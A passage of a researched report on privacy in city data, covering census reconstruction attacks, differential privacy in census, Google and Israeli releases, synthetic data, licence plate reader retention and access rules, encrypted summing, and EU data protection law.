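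These rulings depend mainly on how complete the records are, which is a poor measure of what someone can infer from them. The cameras recorded the Norfolk driver 526 times in four months, or about four times a day, and four points were enough to single out most people in the phone records. If Ana drove to dialysis, a single camera on the road to her hospital would record her car perhaps six times a week. Those records would suggest her illness but reveal almost nothing else about where she goes, so a court that asked only whether police could see all her movements would find no search.

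The judges in all three cases were also ruling on government access to location data that was not linked to other records. OS Investigate links sparse location data to arrests, emergency calls and identity records, so an officer may learn more from it than from dense location data alone.

### Missing error rates

Very few of the systems that join records have published error counts like the one London's Metropolitan Police publishes for its face recognition cameras. SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips, but neither it nor the police has published how many led officers to a crop and how many to someone like Nguyen. According to Reason, an American magazine, police following up high electricity use often find fish tanks, medical devices and people mining cryptocurrency, but without a count, the share of such visits is unknown.

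Police could easily have estimated the missing figure, the share of tips that were correct, by taking 500 tips at random and recording what officers found at each address. The estimate would have been accurate to within about four percentage points. Estimating how many growers the lists missed would have been much harder, because police would have had to check homes that nobody suspected.

TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that Flock's software includes warnings about possible mistakes. Without an error rate, an officer cannot tell from a warning whether such leads are usually right or usually wrong. In Xinjiang, officials recorded sending 64% of the people flagged in that week of 2017 to the camps. That percentage measures how often officials acted on a flag, and it would be just as high if most of the flags were groundless.

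ELITE's address score comes closest to a usable measure because it expresses uncertainty about each person separately, but it would still need testing. A score of 90 out of 100 is informative only if agents find the right person living at about 90 of every 100 addresses with that score, and the government has published no data comparing scores with what agents found.

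## Differential privacy and synthetic data in real releases

A publisher that uses differential privacy must calculate the risk of a release beforehand, which SMUD and the police never did for their tips. The US Census Bureau, Google and Israel's health ministry have all published data this way. Each gave an ε, but it often covers less than a reader might assume, such as only one day of a person's movements. In June 2026 the US government banned the Census Bureau from using differential privacy.

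### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The 2010 census counted 308.7 million people. The Census Bureau protected its tables mainly by swapping, which exchanges the records of some similar households between nearby areas, so nobody can be sure that an unusual family lives where the tables place it.

Researchers led by John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, attacked these tables much as Garfinkel and his co-authors had attacked their made-up block of seven people. They took about 6 billion published figures and searched for individual records that would produce them. Each record had a census block (the smallest area in the tables), sex, age, race and ethnicity. In results Abowd presented in 2019, 46% of the rebuilt records matched a real person on all five items, and 71% did if the age could be a year out. The team then compared the records with commercial databases to find names for 138 million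 people. The names were right for 52 million of them, who made up 17% of the population. In 2021 Abowd told a court that an attacker with better lists of names could have identified up to 179 million people.

Only 38% of the names in the first test were right, and the team had to check the confidential census records to tell which ones.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota objected that the experiment had no control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), they simulated census blocks and invented people of random age and sex. About 53% of the invented people matched somebody in the block. When they also gave each invented person the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41% matched on every item, not far below the Bureau's 46%. Random guesses often match because a block's residents cover many of the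 possible combinations of age and sex. If a block has 100 residents, each equally likely to have any of 160 combinations, a guess matches at least one of them 47% of the time.

The Bureau's researchers replied that guessing works only for people who resemble their neighbours, so *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (Abowd and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on people who don't. With ages grouped into 38 bands, an attacker could confirm from the tables alone that every rebuilt record was correct in 70% of blocks, which held 97 million people. In those blocks, the team inferred race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people who differed from the most common group around them, and for whom guessing that group would therefore have been wrong.

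That answers the objection well, but 3.4 million people are about 1% of the population. Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the early match rates greatly overstated how much the tables improved on guessing.

*Confidence-ranked reconstruction of census microdata from published statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2023) compares records rebuilt from published tables with guesses based only on knowledge of the general population. The software ranks rebuilt records by how often they reappear over many attempts, and the top-ranked records were right much more often than the guesses. The team had no access to the confidential census, so it used simulated census records and public survey data. The results show that detailed tables reveal individual records, but not how many real people the 2010 census tables exposed.

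### Noise in the 2020 census

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with differential privacy. Its software added noise to counts at six geographic levels, from the nation down to the block, then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and small areas added up to larger ones. The Bureau published state populations without noise. The tables that states use to draw voting districts had a total ε of 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on homes.

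An ε of 17.14 allows a result to multiply an attacker's odds by up to 28 million, so the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing. The real protection is probably much better, because the Bureau divided the ε among many tables and all six levels, leaving each block count with a small share and a lot of noise. The new system's output withstood a reconstruction attack by Abowd and colleagues, but this is evidence about that attack only. Later tables from the same census added to the total ε.

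The adjustments produced some strange results in small places. The 2020 tables put 14 people in a Chicago block that consists entirely of a bend in the river. Raising negative counts to zero adds people to nearly empty places, and because the totals are fixed, the software has to subtract people from more populated ones.

*The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) tested a trial version with an ε of about 12, which undercounted racially mixed voting precincts and was too inaccurate for drawing districts of equal population. The Bureau settled on the higher ε soon afterwards. In 2024, the same group found that the final system was about as accurate as swapping and that its errors were generally no larger than other census errors. They could still be substantial for places with few residents.

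According to the Tax Policy Center's *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, the new system let the Bureau give users more detailed tables and tell them more openly how the protection affected the tables' quality. Swapping also introduced errors, but the Bureau kept the details of that method secret.

### The ban on noise

Alabama sued to stop the 2020 system before the Bureau released the data, but the case was dropped. America First Legal, co-founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued in 2025 to force the release of new 2020 results. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that judges ruled the group had sued too late, and that its refiled case challenges a different technique.

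The government then gave the critics much of what they wanted. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order dated 4 June, bans the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. The agencies must instead protect people by "coarsening" (rounding or grouping figures), and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. Statistics already published are unaffected.

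A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), which other leading researchers also signed, argues that the motive is political. It cites the Center for Renewing America, founded by Russell Vought, who now runs the White House budget office. The centre complained that even if the census asked about citizenship, differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". Federal law already makes it a crime to publish census data that identify someone.

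The citizenship question would also make the argument over reconstruction matter more, because an attacker who rebuilt the census could learn who is not a citizen. An attacker who rebuilt the 2010 census learned people's race and ethnicity, which neighbours often know anyway. Hardy (2026) reports in *Counted* that the budget office was reviewing such a question this autumn for the 2030 census.

Coarsening can fail even when every figure covers more than one respondent. Dwork and her co-signatories describe a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau publishes the number of employees in each town's beer businesses, in the two breweries and in the two bottling companies. These four totals leave many possible answers. Suppose it also publishes a total for the two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend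 bottling company. Then

North Bend brewery = ½ × (both breweries − South Bend + publicly owned)

If those totals are 48, 43 and 55, the brewery has 30 employees, and subtraction gives the number at each of the other three firms. Rounding the totals would make these counts less precise, but the Bureau publishes many more totals than these.

The ban has already delayed the American Community Survey, which covers more than 40 topics, including income and commuting. On 2 August, Bureau leaders told statisticians that they were not discontinuing any products, according to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026). Two days later the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the survey, according to a letter from The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users. The Bureau published the one-year estimates on 29 October, the survey's first release under the new policy (Census State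 Data Centers, 2026).

That release was an easy test because it covers only places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a shorter set of tables, and grouping or rounding removes little information at that size. The rules will remove much more from the five-year estimates, which cover neighbourhoods and small counties. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing those estimates in January 2027.

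Plans for the 2030 census remain unsettled. Abowd told NPR that the Bureau would have to redesign the redistricting data completely, and that most mapmakers would find coarsened data unusable. His 2023 study found that withholding figures gave only partial protection and still ruined the data for redistricting. The Bureau plans to publish a trial dataset in mid-2027 and hold a dress rehearsal in 2028. A new president could revoke the order before the count.

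Ruggles wrote in 2025 that the Bureau's work on replacing the community survey with fully synthetic data threatened data quality more than differential privacy did, according to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026). The order blocks that plan too.

### What Google's ε covered

Google's Community Mobility Reports showed how visits to shops, parks, stations, workplaces and homes changed during the pandemic, by country and region. Google added Laplace noise to the daily counts behind them, with a total ε of 2.64 per person per day. If an attacker starts at even odds on whether a person's data for a single day was included, the published results can raise their confidence to at most 93%.

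Google published new figures for each day from February 2020 to October 2022. By the composition rule, the total ε for someone whose phone contributed every day was 79 after 30 days and more than 2,500 by the end. The total for one week of the reports was larger than the ε used for the data on people in the 2020 redistricting tables.

Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022) made the same objection to another Google dataset in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*. The dataset gave weekly counts of the people who travelled between each pair of areas, with an ε of 0.66 for each count. For someone who travels between ten pairs of areas, the guarantee weakens to an ε of 6.6 for that week and 343 for a year of such weeks.

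These totals are worst-case limits. Google's regional counts often covered many thousands of people, which makes membership attacks harder. Google also dropped weekly flows of fewer than about 100. Most of the protection probably came from the size of the crowds, so the same ε would be much riskier for counts at a single tram stop. Guan and colleagues note that publishers of location counts don't yet commonly protect a person's whole day or whole record.

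The Census Bureau had a city dataset of this kind long before Google. Its OnTheMap service has used differential privacy since 2008 to publish where workers live and work, according to Dwork. The 2026 order bans this method for new releases, although the Census Bureau says some related products will keep their noise until it renegotiates its agreements with the states that supply the data.

### Journeys protected one at a time

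Counts don't show routes, so some researchers have proposed publishing each person's journey with noise added. Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Reconstruction Attack on Differential Private Trajectory Protection Mechanisms*. Noise makes journeys look unnatural, such as ships crossing land. The researchers trained a neural network on pairs of real and noisy journeys to turn unnatural paths back into plausible ones.

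On two sets of real journeys protected with an ε of 1 or less, the network cut the published paths' average distance from the true ones by over 68%. An average error of 1 km, for example, would fall to less than 320 m. A network trained on volunteers' journeys still cut the distance by over 60% on taxi journeys protected with an ε of 0.1.

This is consistent with the rule that processing a noisy result can't weaken its guarantee. If an ε of 0.1 really covers a whole journey, the published path can reveal very little about it, and the network must be relying mostly on its general knowledge of how people travel. Otherwise, the ε covers less than the whole journey. Measuring how much the network improves on the noisy path can't show which explanation is right. As with the census, that would require a control, such as a guess by someone who knows the city but has not seen the published path.

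Noise that protects each position separately would be too weak. Suppose Ana's phone reports her position every 15 minutes during five hours at the hospital, and each report is off by about 1 km in a random direction. Averaging the 20 reports reduces the error to about 220 m, close enough to pick out the hospital.

### Synthetic records

A publisher can train a model on real records and release records the model generates, instead of adding noise to the real ones. The model learns, for example, how often each age group has kidney failure and how long such patients stay in hospital. It then draws an age, a diagnosis and a length of stay for each invented patient. No row belongs to a real person, so publishers often present the result as anonymous.

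The model still learned from real people, and its synthetic data can reveal those with rare characteristics. Suppose Ana's district has one kidney patient under 20. If the synthetic file includes such patients in that district, and files generated without this patient's record almost never do, that suggests the patient was in the original data.

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) turned this idea into an attack in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*. As in the attacks on transport counts, the attacker trains a classifier on practice files made with and without the target's record. They tested several kinds of model on hospital and census records. The synthetic data either failed to stop the attack or lost much of its usefulness, and nobody could predict which people a given model would expose. Two models that their developers described as differentially private also leaked information,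 because the software took some details, such as the range of each column, directly from the real data.

*Achilles' Heels* (Meeus, Guépin and colleagues, 2023) later measured how far each real record was from its nearest neighbours. Isolated records were the most exposed, and this measure identified vulnerable people better than earlier methods, even when the model used differential privacy. Many publishers check only that the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than to other real records. An average distance can look safe while a few people are badly exposed, and *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) shows that datasets can pass such tests and still be highly vulnerable to membership inference.

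Work on smart meters supports the same conclusion, though much of it is still at the testing stage. In *Defining 'Good'* (2024), Chai, Chadney and colleagues found that standard attacks were inadequate for judging the risk of synthetic meter data. They added implausible households to the training data, attacked those directly, and found that the choice of ε strongly affected whether the model exposed them. Without these planted households, a publisher might have concluded that the weaker privacy settings were safe.

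In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health released synthetic records of the country's live births in 2014, with a proven differential privacy guarantee of ε = 9.98 for each birth. Hod and Canetti (2024), who helped to design the release, describe it in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*. The ministry and its advisers set accuracy tests in advance and chose a model that passed them. Choosing between models can reveal something about the real data, so they counted the tests towards ε, a step many publishers forget.

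An ε of 9.98 could still let an attacker become nearly certain whether a person's record is in the data. Its main benefit is that the total privacy budget is known and covers the whole process, including the steps that leaked in the models Stadler and her co-authors tested.

### What a claim has to state

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) explains why ε alone is not enough to judge how well a release protects privacy. A reader also needs to know the privacy unit, the δ if there is one, and how much the publisher has already released about the same people. Two values of ε are comparable only if they apply to the same privacy unit.

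| Release | ε | Privacy unit | What the ε leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 census, redistricting tables | 19.61 | One person's or home's record | Later census tables and exact state populations |
| Google mobility reports | 2.64 | One person's day | All other days |
| Google weekly travel flows | 0.66 | One person in one weekly count | The person's other trips |
| Israeli births, 2014 | 9.98 | One birth | Other health statistics about the family |

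The publisher also has to show that its software matches the privacy proof. The guidance warns about rounding errors in generated noise, and about code that reads the real data without counting the privacy loss, a flaw Stadler's team found. Outsiders can check this only if the publisher releases the code or lets someone audit it.

A claim of differential privacy should also identify who can see the original records. In some systems each person's device adds the noise before sending anything, but the Census Bureau and Google added it to data they had already collected. In that case, differential privacy protects people only from those who see the published results. The immigration agents who obtained addresses from Medicaid files did not need published tables, so adding noise to those tables would not have stopped them.

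## Collecting less, keeping it for less time and limiting who can ask

A city can protect people from those with access to the original records by recording less detail, deleting records sooner, keeping them on the device that made them, or restricting who can search them. Each measure also limits what planners or detectives can do with the data.

### Blurring records and hiding small counts

The meter studies showed that coarser readings hide a household's routine much better than they hide whose record it is. Travel records also become less unique only very slowly as they get coarser.

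Publishers who blur records often aim for k-anonymity. *Privacy-Driven Network Data for Smart Cities* (Carvalho, Barata and colleagues, 2025) defines a dataset as k-anonymous if each person in it is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. The comparison covers only details an attacker might already know, such as birth date, sex and occupation. To reach k = 5, a hospital might widen Ana's age band from 50–54 to 50–59 and merge district 14 with a neighbouring district, until at least five women, including Ana, share the same description.

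The rule hides which of the five rows is Ana's, but it doesn't stop the rows from sharing the same medical details. If all five women are on dialysis, anyone who knows that Ana is in the file learns her treatment, as with the three flu patients born in October 1970. If only four are, the attacker can still be 80% sure that Ana is on dialysis. A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires at least l different diagnoses in each group, but "kidney failure" and "awaiting a kidney transplant" count as different diagnoses, and an employer would learn much the same thing from either.

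Two releases that are each safe alone can also be unsafe together. Suppose Ana has attended two hospitals, and each publishes a file in which she could be any of five patients. The first group's diagnoses are kidney failure, asthma, flu, migraine and a broken wrist. The second group's are kidney failure, diabetes, angina, gout and a cataract. Only kidney failure appears in both, so an attacker who knows that she used both hospitals for the same illness can work out her diagnosis. Unlike k-anonymity, differential privacy has a composition rule for this situation.

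K-anonymity works poorly for travel records. Somebody might know any stop or hour in a passenger's history, so in a 5-anonymous fare file each passenger's blurred history would have to be identical to those of at least four others.

The equivalent measure for totals is to hide any count below a minimum. Carvalho and colleagues cite a proposal that Wi-Fi sensors counting passing phones should drop quiet night-time data and any period with fewer than 10 devices. Guan's team found that hiding small counts can stop membership inference but can also remove almost all of a sparse dataset. This removes far less data in a busy square.

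Hiding one figure is rarely enough. If a hospital reports 120, 85 and 60 patients in three districts, hides the fourth count and gives a total of 267, anyone can work out that the hidden count is 2. The hospital has to hide another district's count or drop the total.

### Deleting records sooner

In August 2026 Flock Safety cut the default retention period for its plate reads from 30 days to seven. Existing customers keep their current periods, according to Langley (2026) in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, so a city already on 30 days stays there unless it makes a change. Some are shortening them anyway, including the Milwaukee County sheriff, who is cutting retention from 30 days to seven, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Council Says Mayor’s Flock Changes Don’t Settle Debate*.

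Retention limits elsewhere vary widely. Land Line reports that Virginia's legislature set 21 days and refused the governor's request for 30. Arkansas allows private camera owners 60 days and state agencies up to 150, according to News From The States. The last column below assumes that Ana drives to dialysis three times a week and passes one camera on the way.

| Rule or proposal | Plate reads kept for | Dialysis trips on file |
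|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | None |
| Proposal in Troy, New York | 48 hours | Usually 1 |
| Flock's new default | 7 days | 3 |
| Virginia, Washington state | 21 days | 9 |
| Flock's old default | 30 days | About 13 |
| Arkansas, private owners | 60 days | About 26 |
| Arkansas, state agencies | 150 days | About 64 |
| British police | 1 year | About 156 |

Seven days of data cover one full week of a person's routine. Noreen McKee, the councillor behind the Troy proposal, told WAMC (2026), a public radio station, that a week of data allows "very accurate predictions" about where people go. One of the OS Investigate searches that The Next Web describes, for cars that visited three shops in three days, would also work under a seven-day limit. The search for likely witnesses, which covers 14 days, would lose half its data.

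Shorter retention makes matching harder. In the Singapore study, the estimated success rate for matching regular riders more than tripled when the records covered four weeks instead of one. But shorter retention only helps if nobody keeps copies, because someone who exports each week's records before they expire can build as long a history as they like.

### What police lose

Langley supports the cut with a Flock analysis showing that officers do over 90% of "searches without a full plate" within a week. Those are searches by description, such as a grey hatchback with a roof rack. The figure excludes searches for a known plate, which someone would use to follow a particular driver.

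Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found a quite different pattern when they counted all their searches for a month in spring 2026. The slides that the two police chiefs showed the city council, *Flock Retention and Data Sharing* (Swoboda and McCambridge, 2026), report that 51.8% of the 1,915 searches used data up to seven days old and 38.7% used data 22 to 30 days old. The city's written summary for the same meeting, also titled *Flock Retention and Data Sharing* (City of Fort Collins, 2026), gives the same percentages for how many days into an investigation police made the searches. These measures differ, since a detective may search yesterday's plate reads on day 25 of a case.

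Only 3% of searches fell between 15 and 21 days. The pace of detective work does not easily explain a dip followed by such a large rise. The pattern would be expected if many officers selected the full 30 days every time, in which case the 38.7% is weak evidence of how often old reads were useful. The city could have measured this by recording the age of the reads that led to an arrest. That became unnecessary in June, when the council voted to stop collecting data immediately and remove its 15 cameras, according to KUNC's *Fort Collins drops Flock surveillance, directs data collection to stop* (2026).

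Short retention does limit police investigations. Officers in Troy told WAMC that 48 hours is too short because victims sometimes come forward late or remember details days later. Once the reads are deleted, a warrant can't recover them.

Flock's answer is Evidence Mode, which lets detectives preserve particular reads for an active investigation. The ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* says the seven-day limit would still apply if the feature keeps only reads that police judge to be evidence, but broad searches could preserve large parts of the database indefinitely if it keeps every read a search returns. The ACLU recommends a 48-hour limit.

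### Never building the central record

New Hampshire's plate readers check cars without storing a history of everyone's movements. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, police load lists of stolen cars and wanted people onto the device, which compares each passing plate with the lists. The device may not transmit its reads and must destroy them within three minutes unless, for example, a match leads to an arrest or finds a missing person's car. This keeps Ana's trips out of police records, but it also means police can't look up a burglar's car when the victim calls the next morning.

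The law also requires each force to report every year how many matches led to stops, searches, releases and arrests, the kind of count Sacramento never produced. It is due to be repealed on 1 January 2027 under the state's code, but the New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1059* (2026) proposed to cancel the repeal.

A meter can work in a similar way. With prices that change through the day, the supplier needs only the sum

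bill = (price × reading) added up over every half-hour in the month

and the meter can calculate that itself. The cryptographers Alfredo Rial and George Danezis published a design in 2011 in which the customer's own device computes the bill and attaches a mathematical proof, so the supplier can check the arithmetic without seeing the readings. The supplier must not be free to choose any prices it likes. If it set the price to zero for every half-hour except 06:00 to 06:30 on 2 March, Ana's bill would reveal exactly what she used then.

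A grid operator also needs to know how much a whole street is using, and encrypted summing can supply this total without exposing any home's reading. Each pair of homes shares a secret random number, which one home adds to its reading and the other subtracts. With three homes and the secrets 4.10, 7.25 and 2.60, the messages look like this:

| Home | Reading (kWh) | Secrets | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
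| Ana | 0.31 | + 4.10 + 7.25 | 11.66 |
| First neighbour | 0.52 | − 4.10 + 2.60 | −0.98 |
| Second neighbour | 0.20 | − 7.25 − 2.60 | −9.65 |
| Sum | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |

The secrets cancel, so the operator gets the right total from three numbers that are meaningless on their own. Practical versions use whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, so that each message looks completely random. They also need a backup for meters that go offline, because a missing home's secrets don't cancel.

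Public health agencies in the United States used a related method during the COVID-19 pandemic to collect statistics from phones running exposure-alert apps. Each phone split its report into two shares that were meaningless separately and sent one to each of two servers run by different organisations. Each server added up its shares, and the two combined only the sums. The method kept individual reports private as long as the two organisations did not cooperate to read them.

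Encrypted summing hides the inputs but leaves the total exact, so an attacker can still work out one person's value by subtracting two totals that differ only by that person. The phone system therefore also added random noise.

### Answering questions without releasing records

A hospital authority can keep its records on its own servers and let researchers send queries to them. In England's OpenSAFELY system, researchers write their analysis using dummy data, and the system runs it on patients' real records where they are already stored. Staff check the resulting tables before releasing them. Anyone can read the code afterwards, so a researcher's attempt to look up Ana would be visible to the public.

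Some systems replace the human checker with automatic rules, and researchers have repeatedly broken these. The Australian Bureau of Statistics has an online tool that lets the public build census tables and adds a little random noise to each count. To stop people from averaging the noise away, the tool adds the same noise whenever the same group of people is counted. Hassan Asghar and Dali Kaafar showed how to get round this by splitting the group into parts in different ways and adding up the counts for each split.

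Suppose the noise added to each count is a random whole number from −2 to 2. An attacker who wants the number of women in a district asks how many are under 40 and how many are 40 or over, then adds the two answers. The attacker repeats this with married and unmarried women, then with other splits. Each total contains fresh noise with a standard deviation of 2. The average of 100 totals has a standard deviation of 0.2, so rounding it gives the true count about 99% of the time.

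Diffix, a commercial query system, added noise to its answers that depended on both the wording of the question and the people it covered. In 2019 a team led by Andrea Gadotti found that this noise could reveal private information. They asked pairs of questions whose answers would differ by more or less noise depending on whether the target had a certain trait. On real datasets, they usually inferred the trait correctly.

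Finding such attacks once took experts. Before their work on meters, Cretu and other colleagues automated the search with a program that generates sets of questions, tries them on simulated data where the answers are known, and keeps and alters the sets that work best. Its attacks matched or beat those that people had designed. It is therefore a weak defence for a query system to rely on attackers not thinking of the right question, though capping the number of questions and logging who asked them still help.

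### Limiting who can search

Most cities that hold plate reads rely on access rules, but software settings can override them unnoticed. In Mountain View, California, a statewide search feature had been on for 29 of the city's 30 Flock cameras since they were installed, according to City of Berkeley (2026). Over more than a year, more than 250 agencies ran about 600,000 searches that the city had not authorised. The police chief shut the cameras down in February 2026. In nearby Richmond, the police chief found that a "national lookup" feature had left the city's data open to outside agencies, Richmondside (2026) reports.

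Asking officers for a reason has not worked well either. According to the ACLU, when Flock began blocking searches for forbidden purposes in 2025, officers found they could still search by entering "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason. By the end of 2026, Flock will require a case code for every search, except in emergencies, which it will flag for review. It will also require software that detects abnormal searching and locks the user out. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after the existing audit function exposed misuse. Auditing therefore catches some offenders, but the ACLU notes that nobody can tell whether it catches 95% of them or 5%.

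Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, told the same reporters that searches should require a warrant from a judge. A judge could refuse a search before it happens, whereas an audit finds the officer who stalked a former partner only afterwards.

*Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), a law passed by the Washington State Legislature, bars agencies from using licence plate reads for immigration enforcement and from sharing them beyond authorised agencies in the state, except in court proceedings. Agencies can't buy or sell reads, and they need a warrant for privately held ones. Vendors can't change sharing settings without the agency's knowledge or consent, as happened in Mountain View. Courts must generally exclude evidence that comes from a knowing violation, and deliberate misuse is a crime.

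The law also limits collection near sensitive places, including schools, places of worship, food banks and facilities that offer "protected health care". In Washington that term covers reproductive and gender-affirming care, so a stand-alone dialysis clinic would not qualify. At clinics that do qualify, the ban covers little more than the building and its car park, so a camera a few streets away could record most of the same cars.

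Rules like these work only if people obey them, and a legislature or court can change them. California's ban on sharing customers' electricity use was in force the whole time SMUD was sending lists to the police. The rules also leave police in Washington free to compare plate reads with their own case files, which is much of what OS Investigate does.

### When European law treats a record as personal

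The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires some of these measures. Organisations may collect personal data only for specified purposes, and under the principle of data minimisation the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. Organisations may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than the purposes require, though the regulation sets no fixed time limit. The GDPR also treats research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards exist, so a transport company can often reuse fare records for planning. Police work falls under a separate directive with similar principles.

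All of this applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A person is identifiable if anyone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", considering the cost, the time and the technology available. AI agents can now search for the person behind a location trace at little cost, so a trace that once counted as anonymous may now be personal data, even if the file hasn't changed.

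It is harder to settle whose means of identifying people count. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte, without having told the writers that Deloitte would receive them. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that it should have told them. A lower court disagreed, but in September 2025 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent the case back.

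The judges held that coded data may be anonymous to a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify people, even by comparing the data with other sources. But the agency held the key, and its duty to inform people had to be assessed from its own position when it collected their comments. The ruling concerned the data protection law for the EU's own institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

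If the transport company in Ana's city shared a coded fare file with a university, the file would still be personal data for the company, which would have to tell passengers about the recipient. The university could argue that the file was anonymous to it. That would be difficult to argue if the file included exact stops and times, because a few known trips are enough to single out most passengers, and someone at the university may know a passenger's trips.

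In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as intended to cut businesses' compliance costs. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify anyone using means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. This would write part of the ruling into law, but a broker could then hold a coded travel file outside the GDPR while looking for a buyer who could put names to it.

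EU governments rejected that change in October 2026. They agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). This is their position for negotiations with the European Parliament, so the final wording could still differ. Until the two agree, the existing definition and the court's reading of it apply.

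### Which protection works against which attack

The table assumes that each protection works as its designers intended. "No effect" includes attacks to which a protection does not apply. The last column covers an operator or contractor who already holds the raw records. Adding noise to published totals does not protect against that person, however small the ε.

| Protection | Re-identification | Linkage | Attribute inference | Membership inference | Reconstruction | Operator with the raw records |
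|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser readings | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens, mainly for routines | Weakens | Weakens | No effect, unless the device does the blurring |
| k-anonymity | Weakens | Weakens | No effect if the group shares the trait | No effect | Weakens | No effect |
| Hiding small counts | Weakens | No effect | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | No effect |
| Short retention | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | No effect on totals already published | No effect on totals already published | Weakens |
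| Processing on the device | Stops | Stops | Weakens | No effect | No effect | Stops, as the operator has no raw records |
| Encrypted summing | Stops | Stops | Weakens | No effect | No effect | Stops, as the operator has no raw records |
| Query systems | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | No effect |
| Legal separation | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | No effect | No effect | Weakens |
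| Noise in published totals | No effect on shared records | No effect on shared records | Weakens | Stops, if ε is small and covers the whole person | Stops, on the same conditions | No effect |
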